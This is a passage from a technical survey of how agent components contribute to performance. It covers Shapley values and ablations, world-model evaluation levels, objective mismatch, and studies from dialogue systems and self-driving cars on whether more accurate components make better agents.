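$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

$v(S)$ is the score of an agent that has only the parts in $S$, and the bracketed expression is the change in score when part $i$ joins them. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$.

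Two parts can be added in only two orders. The world model adds nothing if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.15. The planner adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.40, the full gain.

Of that gain, 0.30 appears only when both parts are present, and the Shapley value gives half of it, 0.15, to each. This is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but it does not predict the effect of any particular change. No single step in the example changes the success rate by 0.15. For an engineer deciding whether to delete the world model from the full agent, the relevant figure is the ablation result of 0.30.

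The number of combinations doubles with each added part. Two parts require four agents, five require 32, and ten would require 1,024. Each agent has to run enough times to average out chance.

### Interference between the parts of a language-model agent

In *More Is Not Always Better* (May 2026), Liu tested all 32 combinations of five parts that developers often add to language models: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main experiment used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several sources. The score, F1, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. When adding a part lowers the score, Liu calls the effect cross-component interference.

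The table gives Liu's Shapley values, along with two simpler measures calculated from the same 32 scores.

| Part | Gain when added to the bare model | Loss when removed from the full agent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.237 | 0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.052 | 0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | 0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | 0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

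Tool use contributes far more than any other component on all three measures. Memory helps the bare model but harms the full agent. Planning has the lowest Shapley value, yet removing it from the full agent makes almost no difference, because it mostly lowers the score in agents with fewer components. Structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.068 when it is added to tool use alone, but raises it by 0.094 when planning and reflection are also present.

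These scores come from one run, and small differences between them may be due to chance. Over ten runs, an agent with tools alone averaged 0.233 and the full agent 0.177, a statistically significant difference. Liu acknowledges that the large value for tool use is partly an artefact, because the text describing the tools also told the model how to submit its final answer. Agents without that text did not get this instruction.

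Liu also fitted a formula that gives each part a fixed effect, whatever else is present. It accounts for 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores, but the gap between agents with and without tools accounts for about 86% by itself. Combinations may therefore still matter, and the formula can be a poor guide to which other parts to add even though it fits well.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best agent had tools, structured reasoning and reflection, and scored 0.430. The full agent scored 0.240. Removing planning alone from the full agent would have raised its score to 0.420, although planning's Shapley value on this task is only −0.057. Tools alone scored 0.220, adding reflection raised the score to 0.330, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 0.430. These scores don't support Liu's argument that a developer who started with tools and added parts one at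 a time would have missed the best agent.

Interference also depended on the model. Adding reflection to tools lowered the HotpotQA score with the 8B model but raised it from 0.369 to 0.441 with the larger Llama-3.1-70B. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the full agent and the agent with tools alone performed almost equally well. All five parts were text in a prompt, so the results may not carry over to agents whose memory or planner is a separate program.

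### Replacing modules instead of removing them

Some agents can't run with a part missing, so *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives every module a weak default. Its benchmark, CapaBench, divides an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, with a small model, Llama3-8B, as the default for all four. The testers then substitute a stronger model in all 16 possible combinations of modules and calculate Shapley values from the success rates. A high value for planning therefore means that the stronger model plans more usefully than Llama3-8B does, not that the agent needs planning.

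The values varied greatly between tasks. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all four modules raised success on operating-system tasks from 1% to 61%. Reasoning had a value of 0.458, and no other module exceeded 0.08. On formal proofs, success rose from 5% to 85%, but action had a value of 0.660 and reasoning only 0.057. Writing a formal proof requires exact syntax, which the action module handles in this design.

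Yang and colleagues also used the values to assemble agents from the best modules of different models. In four of seven task groups, the mixed agent beat every agent built on a single model, including in online shopping (43.3% against 37.5%). It tied in two groups and lost in mathematics, scoring 83.8% against 86.6% for Qwen2.5-32B alone. Modules that are valuable on average usually work well together.

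The algebra results show why the average isn't enough. Replacing only the planning module with Claude's lowered success from 21.6% to 18.4%, although this is described as an improvement in the paper's text. Replacing the planning, reasoning and action modules together raised success to 78.0%. A weak action module may be unable to carry out a better plan.

The choice of default model can also change how models rank. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default on a robot task, 92% of pairs of models kept the same order for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, compared with about 50% expected from random reordering. The reflection values were already close to zero, so small changes could easily reverse the order.

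CapaBench also provides a rare direct comparison of Shapley values with standalone scores. The researchers cut successful algebra runs into 2,180 single steps, asked each model to perform them, and had another language model grade the answers. The grades correlated fairly strongly with the Shapley values, at 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action. But the steps all came from successful runs, so the results provide little evidence of how the modules behave after something has gone wrong. The grades measured how sensible the answers were, not whether predictions matched the facts.

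### Measures for world models

A world model can be useful in several ways, each with its own measure. If engineers use the model to choose among finished policies (rules for acting), the model must rank them correctly. Yu and colleagues define pairwise ranking accuracy as the share of pairs of policies that the model orders correctly. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the model predicts 70%, 72% and 40%. Its accuracy is 2/3, even though it would lead the engineers to choose the second-best policy. A related measure, mean maximum rank violation, takes the furthest that each policy falls below a worse one in the model's ranking and averages this over the policies. Both measures are unreliable when there are few policies or when the policies are about equally good.

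If a planner or training procedure uses the model to find new behaviour, the basic measure is policy lift, which is how much better the resulting policy does in the real environment than a baseline policy. Policy lift doesn't show whether the model's own estimate was right. For that, Yu and colleagues use the exploitability gap,

$$\text{XGap} = \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy found with the model's help, $\hat J$ is the return that the model predicts for it, and $J$ is the return it really earns. A large positive gap is a sign of model exploitation, meaning that the optimiser has found behaviour that the model wrongly rates too highly.

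The model with the higher lift can also have the larger gap. In the example with Routes A and B, a baseline agent that picks at random succeeds 55% of the time. The agent with Model 1 succeeds 50% of the time, against a predicted 56%, so its lift is −0.05 and its gap is 0.06. The agent with Model 2 succeeds 60%, against a predicted 90%, so its lift is 0.05 and its gap is 0.30.

Measuring the gap requires running the optimised policy in the real environment. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trained a policy inside a learned model of a video game with ten heroes. In the real game, the policy's wins fell along with its kills and deaths, because it was learning to stop fighting. None of the measurements made inside the model tracked this decline. *Dream-MPC* (2026), by contrast, found only small differences between predicted and actual returns for a policy that swings a simulated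 two-link pendulum upright. The paper suggests this was because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

Reka's *WorldModelGym* uses a measure called return retention, which doesn't require a planner. A fixed, competent policy first plays in the real environment with real images. It then plays in the real environment again, but receives only the images that the world model predicts. Retention is the second return divided by the first. If the policy earns 200 points with real images and 150 with predicted ones, retention is 0.75. The model receives real observations again at fixed intervals, so that it isn't penalised indefinitely for random events it could not have predicted.

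The policy has to be competent, because one that acts at random would do equally well whatever it saw. It also has to be trained without the world model. Reka warns that an agent trained inside a model can learn to avoid the situations that the model gets wrong, so its return stays high despite the model's errors. But even with a fixed policy, retention doesn't measure errors in situations that the policy never reaches.

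### The L0 to L7 ladder

In June 2026, Yu and colleagues sorted the measures used for world models into eight levels. Higher levels give more direct evidence that a model supports good decisions.

| Level | What the tester checks | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Whether the output looks realistic | Video quality, human preference |
| L1 | Whether predictions match recorded futures | Error in pixels or states |
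| L2 | Whether the output fits the instruction and scene | Grades from a language model |
| L3 | Whether it obeys physics and geometry | Tests of contact, depth and motion |
| L4 | Whether different actions have the right effects | Comparing actions from the same state |
| L5 | Whether predicted rewards and outcomes are right | Reward error, calibration of success |
| L6 | Whether the model evaluates policies correctly | Ranking accuracy, correlation |
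| L7 | Whether using the model improves decisions | Policy lift, planning success |

L0 to L3 assess the generated output. L4 is the first level that clearly separates a model suitable for decisions from one that only generates plausible videos. L6 is weaker evidence than L7 because it uses a fixed set of policies, and an optimiser can move into situations that none of those policies reached. But L7 scores depend on the whole agent, so Yu and colleagues recommend reporting them with L4 to L6.

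The levels differ in several ways at once, and a model can do well on a high level and badly on a lower one. For example, a model that predicts only internal encodings may produce no images and still be good for planning. The ladder therefore ranks kinds of evidence for a particular claim, and a model does not have to pass the levels in order.

Yu and colleagues then checked which levels researchers report. Among roughly forty papers whose models were meant to train, evaluate or guide policies, L1 and L7 were the most common, and many papers reported only those two. Such a paper shows that the model predicts recorded data and that the whole system works, but not how much the model contributed. About a dozen papers measured L6, and essentially none reported an exploitability gap. The counts come from the measures listed in the survey's tables, not from a full audit of each paper, so they may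 miss some gap measurements in appendices.

Running all of these tests on real robots is expensive. Yu and colleagues suggest at least comparing a few actions from matched starting positions, ranking three to five policies of clearly different strength, and checking whether the model's highest-rated plans succeed when the robot carries them out.

### When other parts compensate

Ablation can make a useful part look useless if another part can do the same job. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither of two location sensors, and 60% of the time with either one or both. Removing either sensor costs nothing, yet removing both costs 0.40. Each has a Shapley value of 0.20. An engineer who wants to save money can safely remove one sensor, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the two ablations that the agent doesn't need to know its location. (Biologists face the same difficulty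 when they damage part of a brain to find out what it does.)

Learning makes it harder to detect when other parts compensate for a missing one. If the tester disables a part and retrains the agent, the remaining parts may learn to do its work, and performance will then drop only slightly. If the tester does not retrain the agent, the remaining parts may fail because they receive inputs unlike any they met in training, which makes the disabled part look more important than it is. Engineers can use the performance drop without retraining to estimate what happens if the part breaks during use, and the drop after retraining to help decide whether to build the next version without it.

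## Do more accurate components make better agents?

More accurate components often make better agents, but not reliably. Some studies that measured both accuracy and task success found almost no relation between them. Others found that a score for the component alone ranked systems in nearly the same order as task success did. The results depend on which kind of accuracy the researchers measured, which situations they tested it in, how much the models differed, and how the rest of the agent used the predictions.

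### The origin of "objective mismatch"

Lambert, Amos and colleagues introduced the term "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They studied agents that learn a world model by maximising log-likelihood and then use it to plan for the highest total reward. The model's training does not take reward into account, so it penalises an error that ruins a plan the same as a harmless error of the same size.

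Lambert and colleagues tested whether models with higher likelihood also earn more reward, using 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. They measured each model's average reward over ten trials and its likelihood on three kinds of data. On recordings of expert behaviour, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more, though with many exceptions. There was no clear trend on data that covered the whole range of possible states. A likely reason is that a successful cartpole agent keeps the pole nearly upright, so it hardly matters how well the model predicts a pole that has already fallen.

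Better predictions also did not always bring higher rewards as training continued. On cartpole, the prediction error was still falling slowly after 500 passes through the data, but some agents' rewards had already peaked and begun to drop.

Lambert and colleagues then tried to lower a model's reward without lowering its likelihood. They took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and used a search algorithm to adjust the last layer of its network, which holds about 1% of the parameters. The algorithm minimized reward, with a large penalty for any loss of likelihood. Reward fell to 98, while likelihood improved slightly. Plans made with the original and adjusted models were similar except at one moment. This proves that a model can do equally well on the standard test and be much worse for the agent. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers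 searched for one deliberately.

They also tried to fix this by giving each training example less weight the further it lay from an expert's path. The agents did better with small datasets. But they did worse when the training data came only from states very close to the path, because they had no reliable predictions once they strayed from it. The method also requires an expert's path, which engineers often don't have.

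### Realistic video and accurate video

Those experiments used small networks and two simulated tasks. In October 2025, *World-in-World* compared accuracy and usefulness in much larger world models that generate video, testing a range of them in the same kind of agent. The agent proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each plan's results, and the agent carries out the plan whose results score best. In one task, active recognition, the agent must identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle, and it can move to get a better view.

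A vision-language model without a world model succeeded in 50.27% of 551 episodes. Adding any of the tested world models raised the success rate, to between 55.35% and 64.79%. With the best one, Runway's Gen4, the agent also needed an average of 4.06 steps instead of 6.24.

The paper concludes that controllability matters more than visual quality, but the names of these measures can mislead. Controllability is an accuracy score, based on the difference between the images the model predicted and the true ones. The visual quality score came from two networks trained to match human preferences, not from comparison with real events. Models that predicted the agent's observations more accurately tended to make the agent more successful, while models that produced better-looking images did not.

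Further training on recorded actions and their results also raised the success rate with Wan2.1, an open video model, from 58.26% to 62.61%. However, the trained version also received the agent's actions directly instead of as text and worked from panoramic images, so better predictions may not explain the whole gain. Gen4 had the highest success rate of all the models, without this training.

World models helped much less when a robot arm had to handle objects. The vision-language model succeeded 44.5% of the time by itself and 46.5% with the best world model, a difference of four attempts in 200. The paper suggests that contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of view.

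*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 world models to compare the quality of their videos with their usefulness for two-armed robots. It averaged 16 measures of video quality into a single score, which correlated at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos. The score correlated less strongly with the robots' success, at 0.600 when robots were trained on the generated videos and 0.360 when the world model itself planned the robot's movements.

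However, only six models took the two robot tests. With six, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to differ clearly from zero, so the lower figures are compatible with anything from no relation to a strong one. The average also mixes very different qualities, such as attractive lighting and the accuracy of the robot arm's path. Path accuracy seems more relevant to planning, but its rank correlation with the six models' average success, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.3.

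One reason may be that a model can suit one use but not another. A robot trained on 25 videos from a model called RoboMaster pressed a bell in 68% of attempts, slightly more than one trained on real recordings (66%). When RoboMaster planned the movements itself, the success rate was 20%.

*WorldArena 2.0*, published by Shang, Tang and colleagues in May 2026, added the sense of touch. Three world models predicted touch-sensor readings as well as images, and another network turned their predictions into movements. Wan2.2 predicted touch most accurately and succeeded in every attempt to plug in an HDMI cable. Vidar succeeded in 70% of attempts and Genie Envisioner in none. But all three failed every time at lifting a bottle, which a simpler system without a world model managed 80% of the time. Shang and colleagues attribute these failures to poor planning over long periods.

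### Predicting how often a robot will succeed

Some engineers use world models to compare finished policies without running each one on a real robot. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran three policies on four tasks, both in their world model and on a real robot. Their model's 12 predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones, compared with 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World, two rival models.

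ProWorld was also more accurate than Ctrl-World on a separate video-prediction test, scoring 30.39 out of 100 for the robot's path against Ctrl-World's 6.09. In this case the more accurate model was more useful, but the models differ in other ways. ProWorld also predicts the positions of the robot's joints, which the policies need as input, and Wang and colleagues had trained it on recordings of the same robot and tasks.

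They also added failures to the training data. Most robot recordings show successful attempts, so a model may generate a video of a successful lift even when the gripper has missed the object. The team made simulated recordings of missed grasps to correct this. Before the change, the line that best fitted the results was

$$\text{predicted success} = 0.76 \times \text{real success} + 18.41,$$

in percentage points. Afterwards it was $0.82 \times \text{real success} + 10.53$. For a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time, the typical prediction fell from about 26% to 19%. The correlation hardly changed, rising from 0.93 to 0.95. Before the change, then, the model predicted more than twice the true success rate for a weak policy despite a correlation of 0.93. Engineers could have trusted it to pick out the better policies, but not to decide whether a weak one was good enough to use.

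Even the ranking calls for some caution, because the 12 results come from tasks that may differ in difficulty. A model that predicted only how hard each task was could achieve a high correlation without distinguishing good policies from bad ones. Each task has only three policies, so few comparisons would reveal this.

The choice of test also matters. Ctrl-World did worst in the *ProWorld* comparison, but in *WorldArena* its predictions for five policies agreed closely with a simulator's results. It did better there than Cosmos-Predict 2.5, which produced sharper images but less accurate arm movements. *WorldArena* trained the models on data from that simulator where possible, which may explain Ctrl-World's better result.

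Results from simulators may not carry over to real robots either. In *WorldArena 2.0*, the models' success rates in two simulators correlated much more with each other than with success rates on a real robot. With CogVideoX as the planner, a simulated robot succeeded in 8% and 16% of attempts at two tasks in one simulator and 2% in the other. A real robot using the same planner failed every attempt at one task and completed the other half the time. All the real-robot results are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per task, so chance may account for some of the disagreement.

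### World models that predict text

Some agents act in environments made entirely of text, where a world model predicts the next message. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this for several such environments and measured how often the predicted message exactly matched the real one. They also let agents act inside the world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's normal success rate to get what they call the consistency ratio. A ratio of 1 means plans made inside the model work as well as plans made in the real environment.

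The table shows the results for a world model built on Qwen2.5-7B, with the ratio averaged over seven agents.

| Environment | Exact matches | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The two environments with nearly perfect predictions also have high ratios. But the model's plans work much better in TextWorld than in WebShop, even though it has fewer exact matches in TextWorld. The TextWorld test counts a correct prediction as wrong if the wording differs, but different wording does an agent little harm. In WebShop, the model has to guess what a search will find, so an agent may plan to buy something the shop doesn't list. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for GPT-4o rose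 from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The ratio also depends on which agent uses the model. The training data came from GPT-4o, and weaker agents often do things that GPT-4o would not. In SciWorld, a model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o recordings had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on 1,000 recordings from each of four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised it to 0.81. The average ratio for those four agents fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79. As in the cartpole experiments, accuracy helped in the situations that the agent reached.

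Li and colleagues also tested whether the world model improved an agent's decisions. A purchase in WebShop ends the episode, so they had agents simulate each purchase first and go ahead only if the model predicted success. Every agent did better with this check. The study did not test the same agent with world models of different accuracy, so it shows that a fairly accurate model helps but not how much a more accurate one would add.

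### The same world model in different agents

Those WebShop results varied widely between agents, although all of them used the same world model. Checking raised the success rate by at most 15.6 percentage points for GPT-4-turbo and 1.6 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% without checking to 33.3% with up to two checks, but was 25.6% with up to fifty. Li and colleagues think that repeated checks changed the agent's behaviour and took it into situations that the world model predicted less well.

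*World-in-World* found similar differences. The trained version of Wan2.1 raised success at active recognition by 12 percentage points for the vision-language model and by 24 points for an agent that followed simple rules. Both ended up at about 63%, so the rule-following agent gained more because it started lower. Success with another world model, SVD, rose from 53.36% to 60.98% when the number of simulated futures per episode increased from 3 to 11, even though the world model itself was no more accurate.

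The ranking of world models can depend on the other learned components used with them. *WorldArena 2.0* trained a robot policy by trial and error in each of seven world models, then tested it in a standard simulator. A separate reward model judged each practice attempt. All seven world models improved the policy. On the bell task, success rose from 43.75% to 75.00% after practice in the best world model, compared with 87.30% after practice in the simulator itself. With a reward model trained for the purpose, practice in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 led to 67.38% success and practice in OpenSora to 56.25%. With a general vision-language model as the judge, the figures were 54.10% and 55.27%. Changing the reward model eliminated Cosmos-Predict 2.5's 11-point lead, even though both world models stayed the same.

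### Dialogue systems

Dialogue researchers ran into the same problem years earlier. Their systems, which helped people book restaurants or trains, were often pipelines of components. One component interpreted each sentence, a state tracker recorded what the user wanted, a policy chose a response, and a generator put it into words. Researchers usually tested each component separately on recorded conversations.

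In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) assembled 16 complete systems and tested them on 1,000 goals with a simulated user. A conversation counted as a success if the user got all the requested information and a suitable booking within 20 turns. Four of the systems differed only in their state trackers.

| State tracker | Whole state correct | Individual entries correct | System success |
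|---|---|---|---|
| COMER | 48.79% | 95.52% | 17.3% |
| TRADE | 48.62% | 96.92% | 22.4% |
| SUMBT | 46.65% | 96.44% | 27.8% |
| MDBT | 15.57% | 89.53% | 18.8% |

TRADE was more accurate than SUMBT on both measures, but its system succeeded less often. The 5.4-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce over 1,000 conversations. SUMBT also beat TRADE when both worked with a different policy, by 40.4% to 30.8%, so the reversal did not depend on a single policy. COMER got the whole state right most often, but its system was the worst of the four. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that errors in the recorded right answers may be responsible, which would make the accuracy test partly inaccurate.

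For the component that interprets sentences, the more accurate version also belonged to the more successful system. A version based on BERT, a language model, scored 86.21 on the standalone test, against 83.27 for the alternative, and its system succeeded 80.9% of the time, against 77.6%. The difference in success rates is small enough that chance could explain it, so this evidence that accuracy and success go together is weaker than the evidence for the reversal.

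The four trackers did badly partly because of how they fitted into the pipeline. They recorded facts such as the price range a user wanted, but the policy also needed the user's intent, such as confirming a booking, which they left out. The BERT system kept the intent, which helps explain its much higher success rate.

The simulated user was another possible source of error. When people tested five of the systems, success rates fell, in one case from 40.4% to 14%. The TRADE system was not among them, so nobody knows whether SUMBT would have kept its lead with real users. Most current assistants use large language models instead of these pipelines, but the results are still useful because few studies compare interchangeable truth-tracking components in complete systems.

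### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car may have a component that predicts where other road users will go. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) combined leading predictors with different motion planners. More accurate predictors did not always lead to better driving. Driving quality also depended on whether predictions stayed consistent from one moment to the next and whether they suited the planner. Predictors with up to 86% fewer parameters sometimes led to equally good or better driving.

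Most of the debate about driving concerns a different score, the distance between the car's planned path and the path a human driver took. This measures how well a system predicts a human driver, but two different paths around a parked van may be equally safe. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation in 2023 between this score and the quality of closed-loop driving. In 2024, Li, Yu and colleagues matched the best scores on a popular benchmark with a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration and had no information about the road.

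Newer systems show the same problem. Wang and colleagues list the error and driving score of seven planners. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73, but the second-worst driving score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 and the best driving score, 65.89. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, but the seven pairs of figures give −0.14. With so few planners, neither value is strong evidence of a relationship. TCP has by far the largest error and the lowest driving score, and among the other six planners, larger errors go with slightly better driving.

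*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that one system's plans were closer to the human path in simulated episodes that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m away) than in completed episodes (2.0 m). The collisions may have happened in different kinds of traffic, so this doesn't mean that following the human path is dangerous. The paper's method gives clearer evidence that a system can drive better without its plans getting much closer to the human path. It raised the driving scores of two systems by 16.5 and 9.5 points while changing their average distance from that path by only centimetres, and one system's plans moved slightly further away.

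Researchers have responded by changing the test. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) converted errors in steering and braking into errors in the path that the car would follow. The path errors matched closed-loop success better than the errors in separate commands did. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, drops the comparison with a human path and scores the likely results of a four-second plan:

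$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}.$$

$NC$ measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and $DAC$ measures whether it stays in the drivable area. $TTC$ measures the safety margin before a possible collision, $C$ is comfort, and $EP$ is progress along the route. Because $NC$ and $DAC$ multiply everything else, a plan that leaves the drivable area can score zero however much progress it makes.

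Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and closed-loop driving. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and only 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so this part of the test barely separated them, and its low correlation doesn't mean that collisions are unimportant.

The new score probably works better because it resembles the final task more closely. Like the closed-loop test, it rewards progress and safety instead of agreement with one recorded driver. Its success is therefore good evidence for using a well-designed open-loop test, but not for the claim that a more accurate component makes a better driver.

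The remaining disagreements are hard to explain. SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say their closed-loop test scores slow driving separately. Chance may contribute, because repeated runs of the same planner can differ by about five points. Another possible cause is that the other cars in NAVSIM follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does, so the test can't show another driver braking after the planner's car cuts in.

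For this reason, some benchmarks now include both kinds of test. *WorkIng* (2026), which covers highway roadworks, combines recorded drives with a simulator. The simulator can reveal when a planner is safe only because it barely moves. The open-loop test doesn't penalize this lack of progress, because the recording determines how far the car travels.

### Versions of one model and rival models

Driving also provides some of the best evidence that accuracy and success improve together. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from Waymo, studied a series of versions of one model trained with increasing amounts of computing power. Their open-loop error fell steadily, and so did the number of failures when they drove in a simulation. The failures followed a curve of the form

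$$\eta(C) = aC^{b} + K,$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing power, $b$ is negative, and $K$ is the number of failures that would remain however much computing power the engineers used. The report concludes that open-loop results can be a good guide to closed-loop driving, and notes that earlier studies with the opposite result, including the one by Bouzidi and colleagues, had compared different models. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found similar curves for collisions and for leaving the road as the amount of training data grew. For the models that learned by imitation, the improvement levelled off after about 20,000 recorded scenes.

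These results can be partly reconciled. In Waymo's series, extra computing power reduced both prediction errors and driving failures, so the two would be correlated even if the smaller errors didn't prevent the failures. An engineer planning to train a larger version of the same model can still use the open-loop score to estimate how much better it will drive. But the series doesn't show that a rival model with a lower error would drive better, because it may make different kinds of mistakes.

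Even among versions of one model, the more accurate version does not always make a better agent. Lambert and colleagues trained all their cartpole models with the same method, but the models' likelihood had no clear relation to reward when the test data covered every kind of state.

The size of the differences also matters, because it should be easier to tell a poor component from a good one with a standalone test than to choose between two good ones. Among Wang and colleagues' eight planners, the four with the lowest NAVSIM scores rank in the same order in closed-loop driving, while the rank correlation among the top four is only 0.6. This fits the expectation, but four planners are too few to establish a pattern. The motion predictors that Bouzidi and colleagues studied were probably hard to choose between, since researchers were by then competing to improve accuracy by centimetres.

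## Why can a less accurate model lead to better decisions?

An agent with a perfect world model can predict exactly how much reward any policy will earn. With an imperfect model, the error in predicted reward has a mathematical limit, which shrinks as the model's own errors shrink. But at realistic levels of model error this limit is very large, so two models with the same limit can lead to very different decisions, depending largely on where their errors occur and how the planner uses their predictions.

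### The simulation lemma

Theorists call the guarantee the simulation lemma. It concerns a policy's value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from following that policy. Later rewards count for less because a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

The simplest version assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the model has the correct rewards, so that it can only be wrong about what happens next. It measures this error by the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next state. If a robot really slips 2% of the time and the model predicts 2.5%, the distance is $0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01$. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$ for every state and action, then for every policy

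$$|\text{predicted value} - \text{true value}| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that earns the maximum reward at every step has a value of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the lemma limits the error in a policy's predicted value to 49.5, about half that maximum. The limit on the value lost by choosing a worse policy is twice as high, because the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the one the agent chooses. Guaranteeing that predicted values are within one point of the true values would require an $\epsilon$ of about 0.0002.

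The bound is so high partly because the usual proof is wasteful. It lets the model misplace another half a percent of the probability at every step, which adds up to 150% after 300 steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the predicted and true distributions overlap. At least 99.5% of the overlap survives each step, so at least 22% remains after 300 steps. Their limit is

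$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)},$$

which is about 33.1 in this case. No lower limit is possible, because one example reaches it. An agent is in a state that pays 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a state that pays nothing forever. The true value is 100 and the predicted value is 66.9.

In that example, every error points the same way and leads to the worst possible place. If the model instead predicted a 0.5% chance of moving to another state that also pays 1 forever, the L1 distance would be the same and the predicted value would be exactly right. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula that takes this into account. The misjudgement of a policy equals

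$$\left|\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s,a)-P^*(s'|s,a)\big)\,V(s')\Big]\right|.$$

$P$ and $P^*$ are the predicted and true probabilities of the next state $s'$, and $V$ is the value the model gives to each next state. The average is over the states and actions that the policy actually leads to. An error therefore matters only if the agent reaches the situation where it occurs and the error changes the expected value of what follows.

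The lemma also measures error by L1 distance, whereas most engineers use squared error. Suppose a model predicts that a cup will be at 1.00 m and it ends up at 1.01 m. The squared error is tiny, but the predicted and actual positions are different states with no overlap, so the L1 distance is 2, the highest possible. Jiang suggests that squared error is still a reasonable measure when value changes smoothly with position. A centimetre hardly matters in the middle of a table, but at the edge it may decide whether the cup falls.

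### Errors that do not affect any choice

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much it matters where a model's errors fall. Their agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six give the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a colour and a wandering object, which never affect the outcome. The researchers made each model by adding random noise to the predictions of the true rules, so they controlled exactly where it went wrong.

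Two of these models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had noise only in the distractions, and its agent succeeded 97% of the time, as often as with a perfect model. The second had most of its noise in the relevant numbers, and its agent succeeded 37% of the time. Across 55 models, including seven learned ones, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25. The correlation was −0.84 when error was measured on just the six relevant numbers, weighted by importance.

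Small errors in the relevant numbers did no harm either. The planner rounded each position to the nearest grid square, so an error of less than half a square did not change the action. As the noise increased, the success rate stayed level at first and then fell sharply.

Part of this result was built in, since the planner used only the six relevant numbers and Wang and colleagues knew from the start which ones they were. When they tried to estimate relevance from a learned model instead, they reported a negative result. An engineer with a real robot would face the same difficulty in estimating relevance.

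### Capacity spent on irrelevant detail

A model with limited capacity has to leave something out, and training for accuracy can make it leave out information needed for good decisions. Suppose one of two doors is open each day, the left on 90% of days and the right on 10%. A lamp shows which door is open. A nearby billboard shows each of two pictures equally often, and yesterday's picture determines today's. A very small model can learn the lamp or the billboard, but not both.

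| What the model learns | Log score for the door | Log score for the billboard | Total (lower is better) | Agent gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The billboard | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 | 90% |
| The lamp | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 100% |

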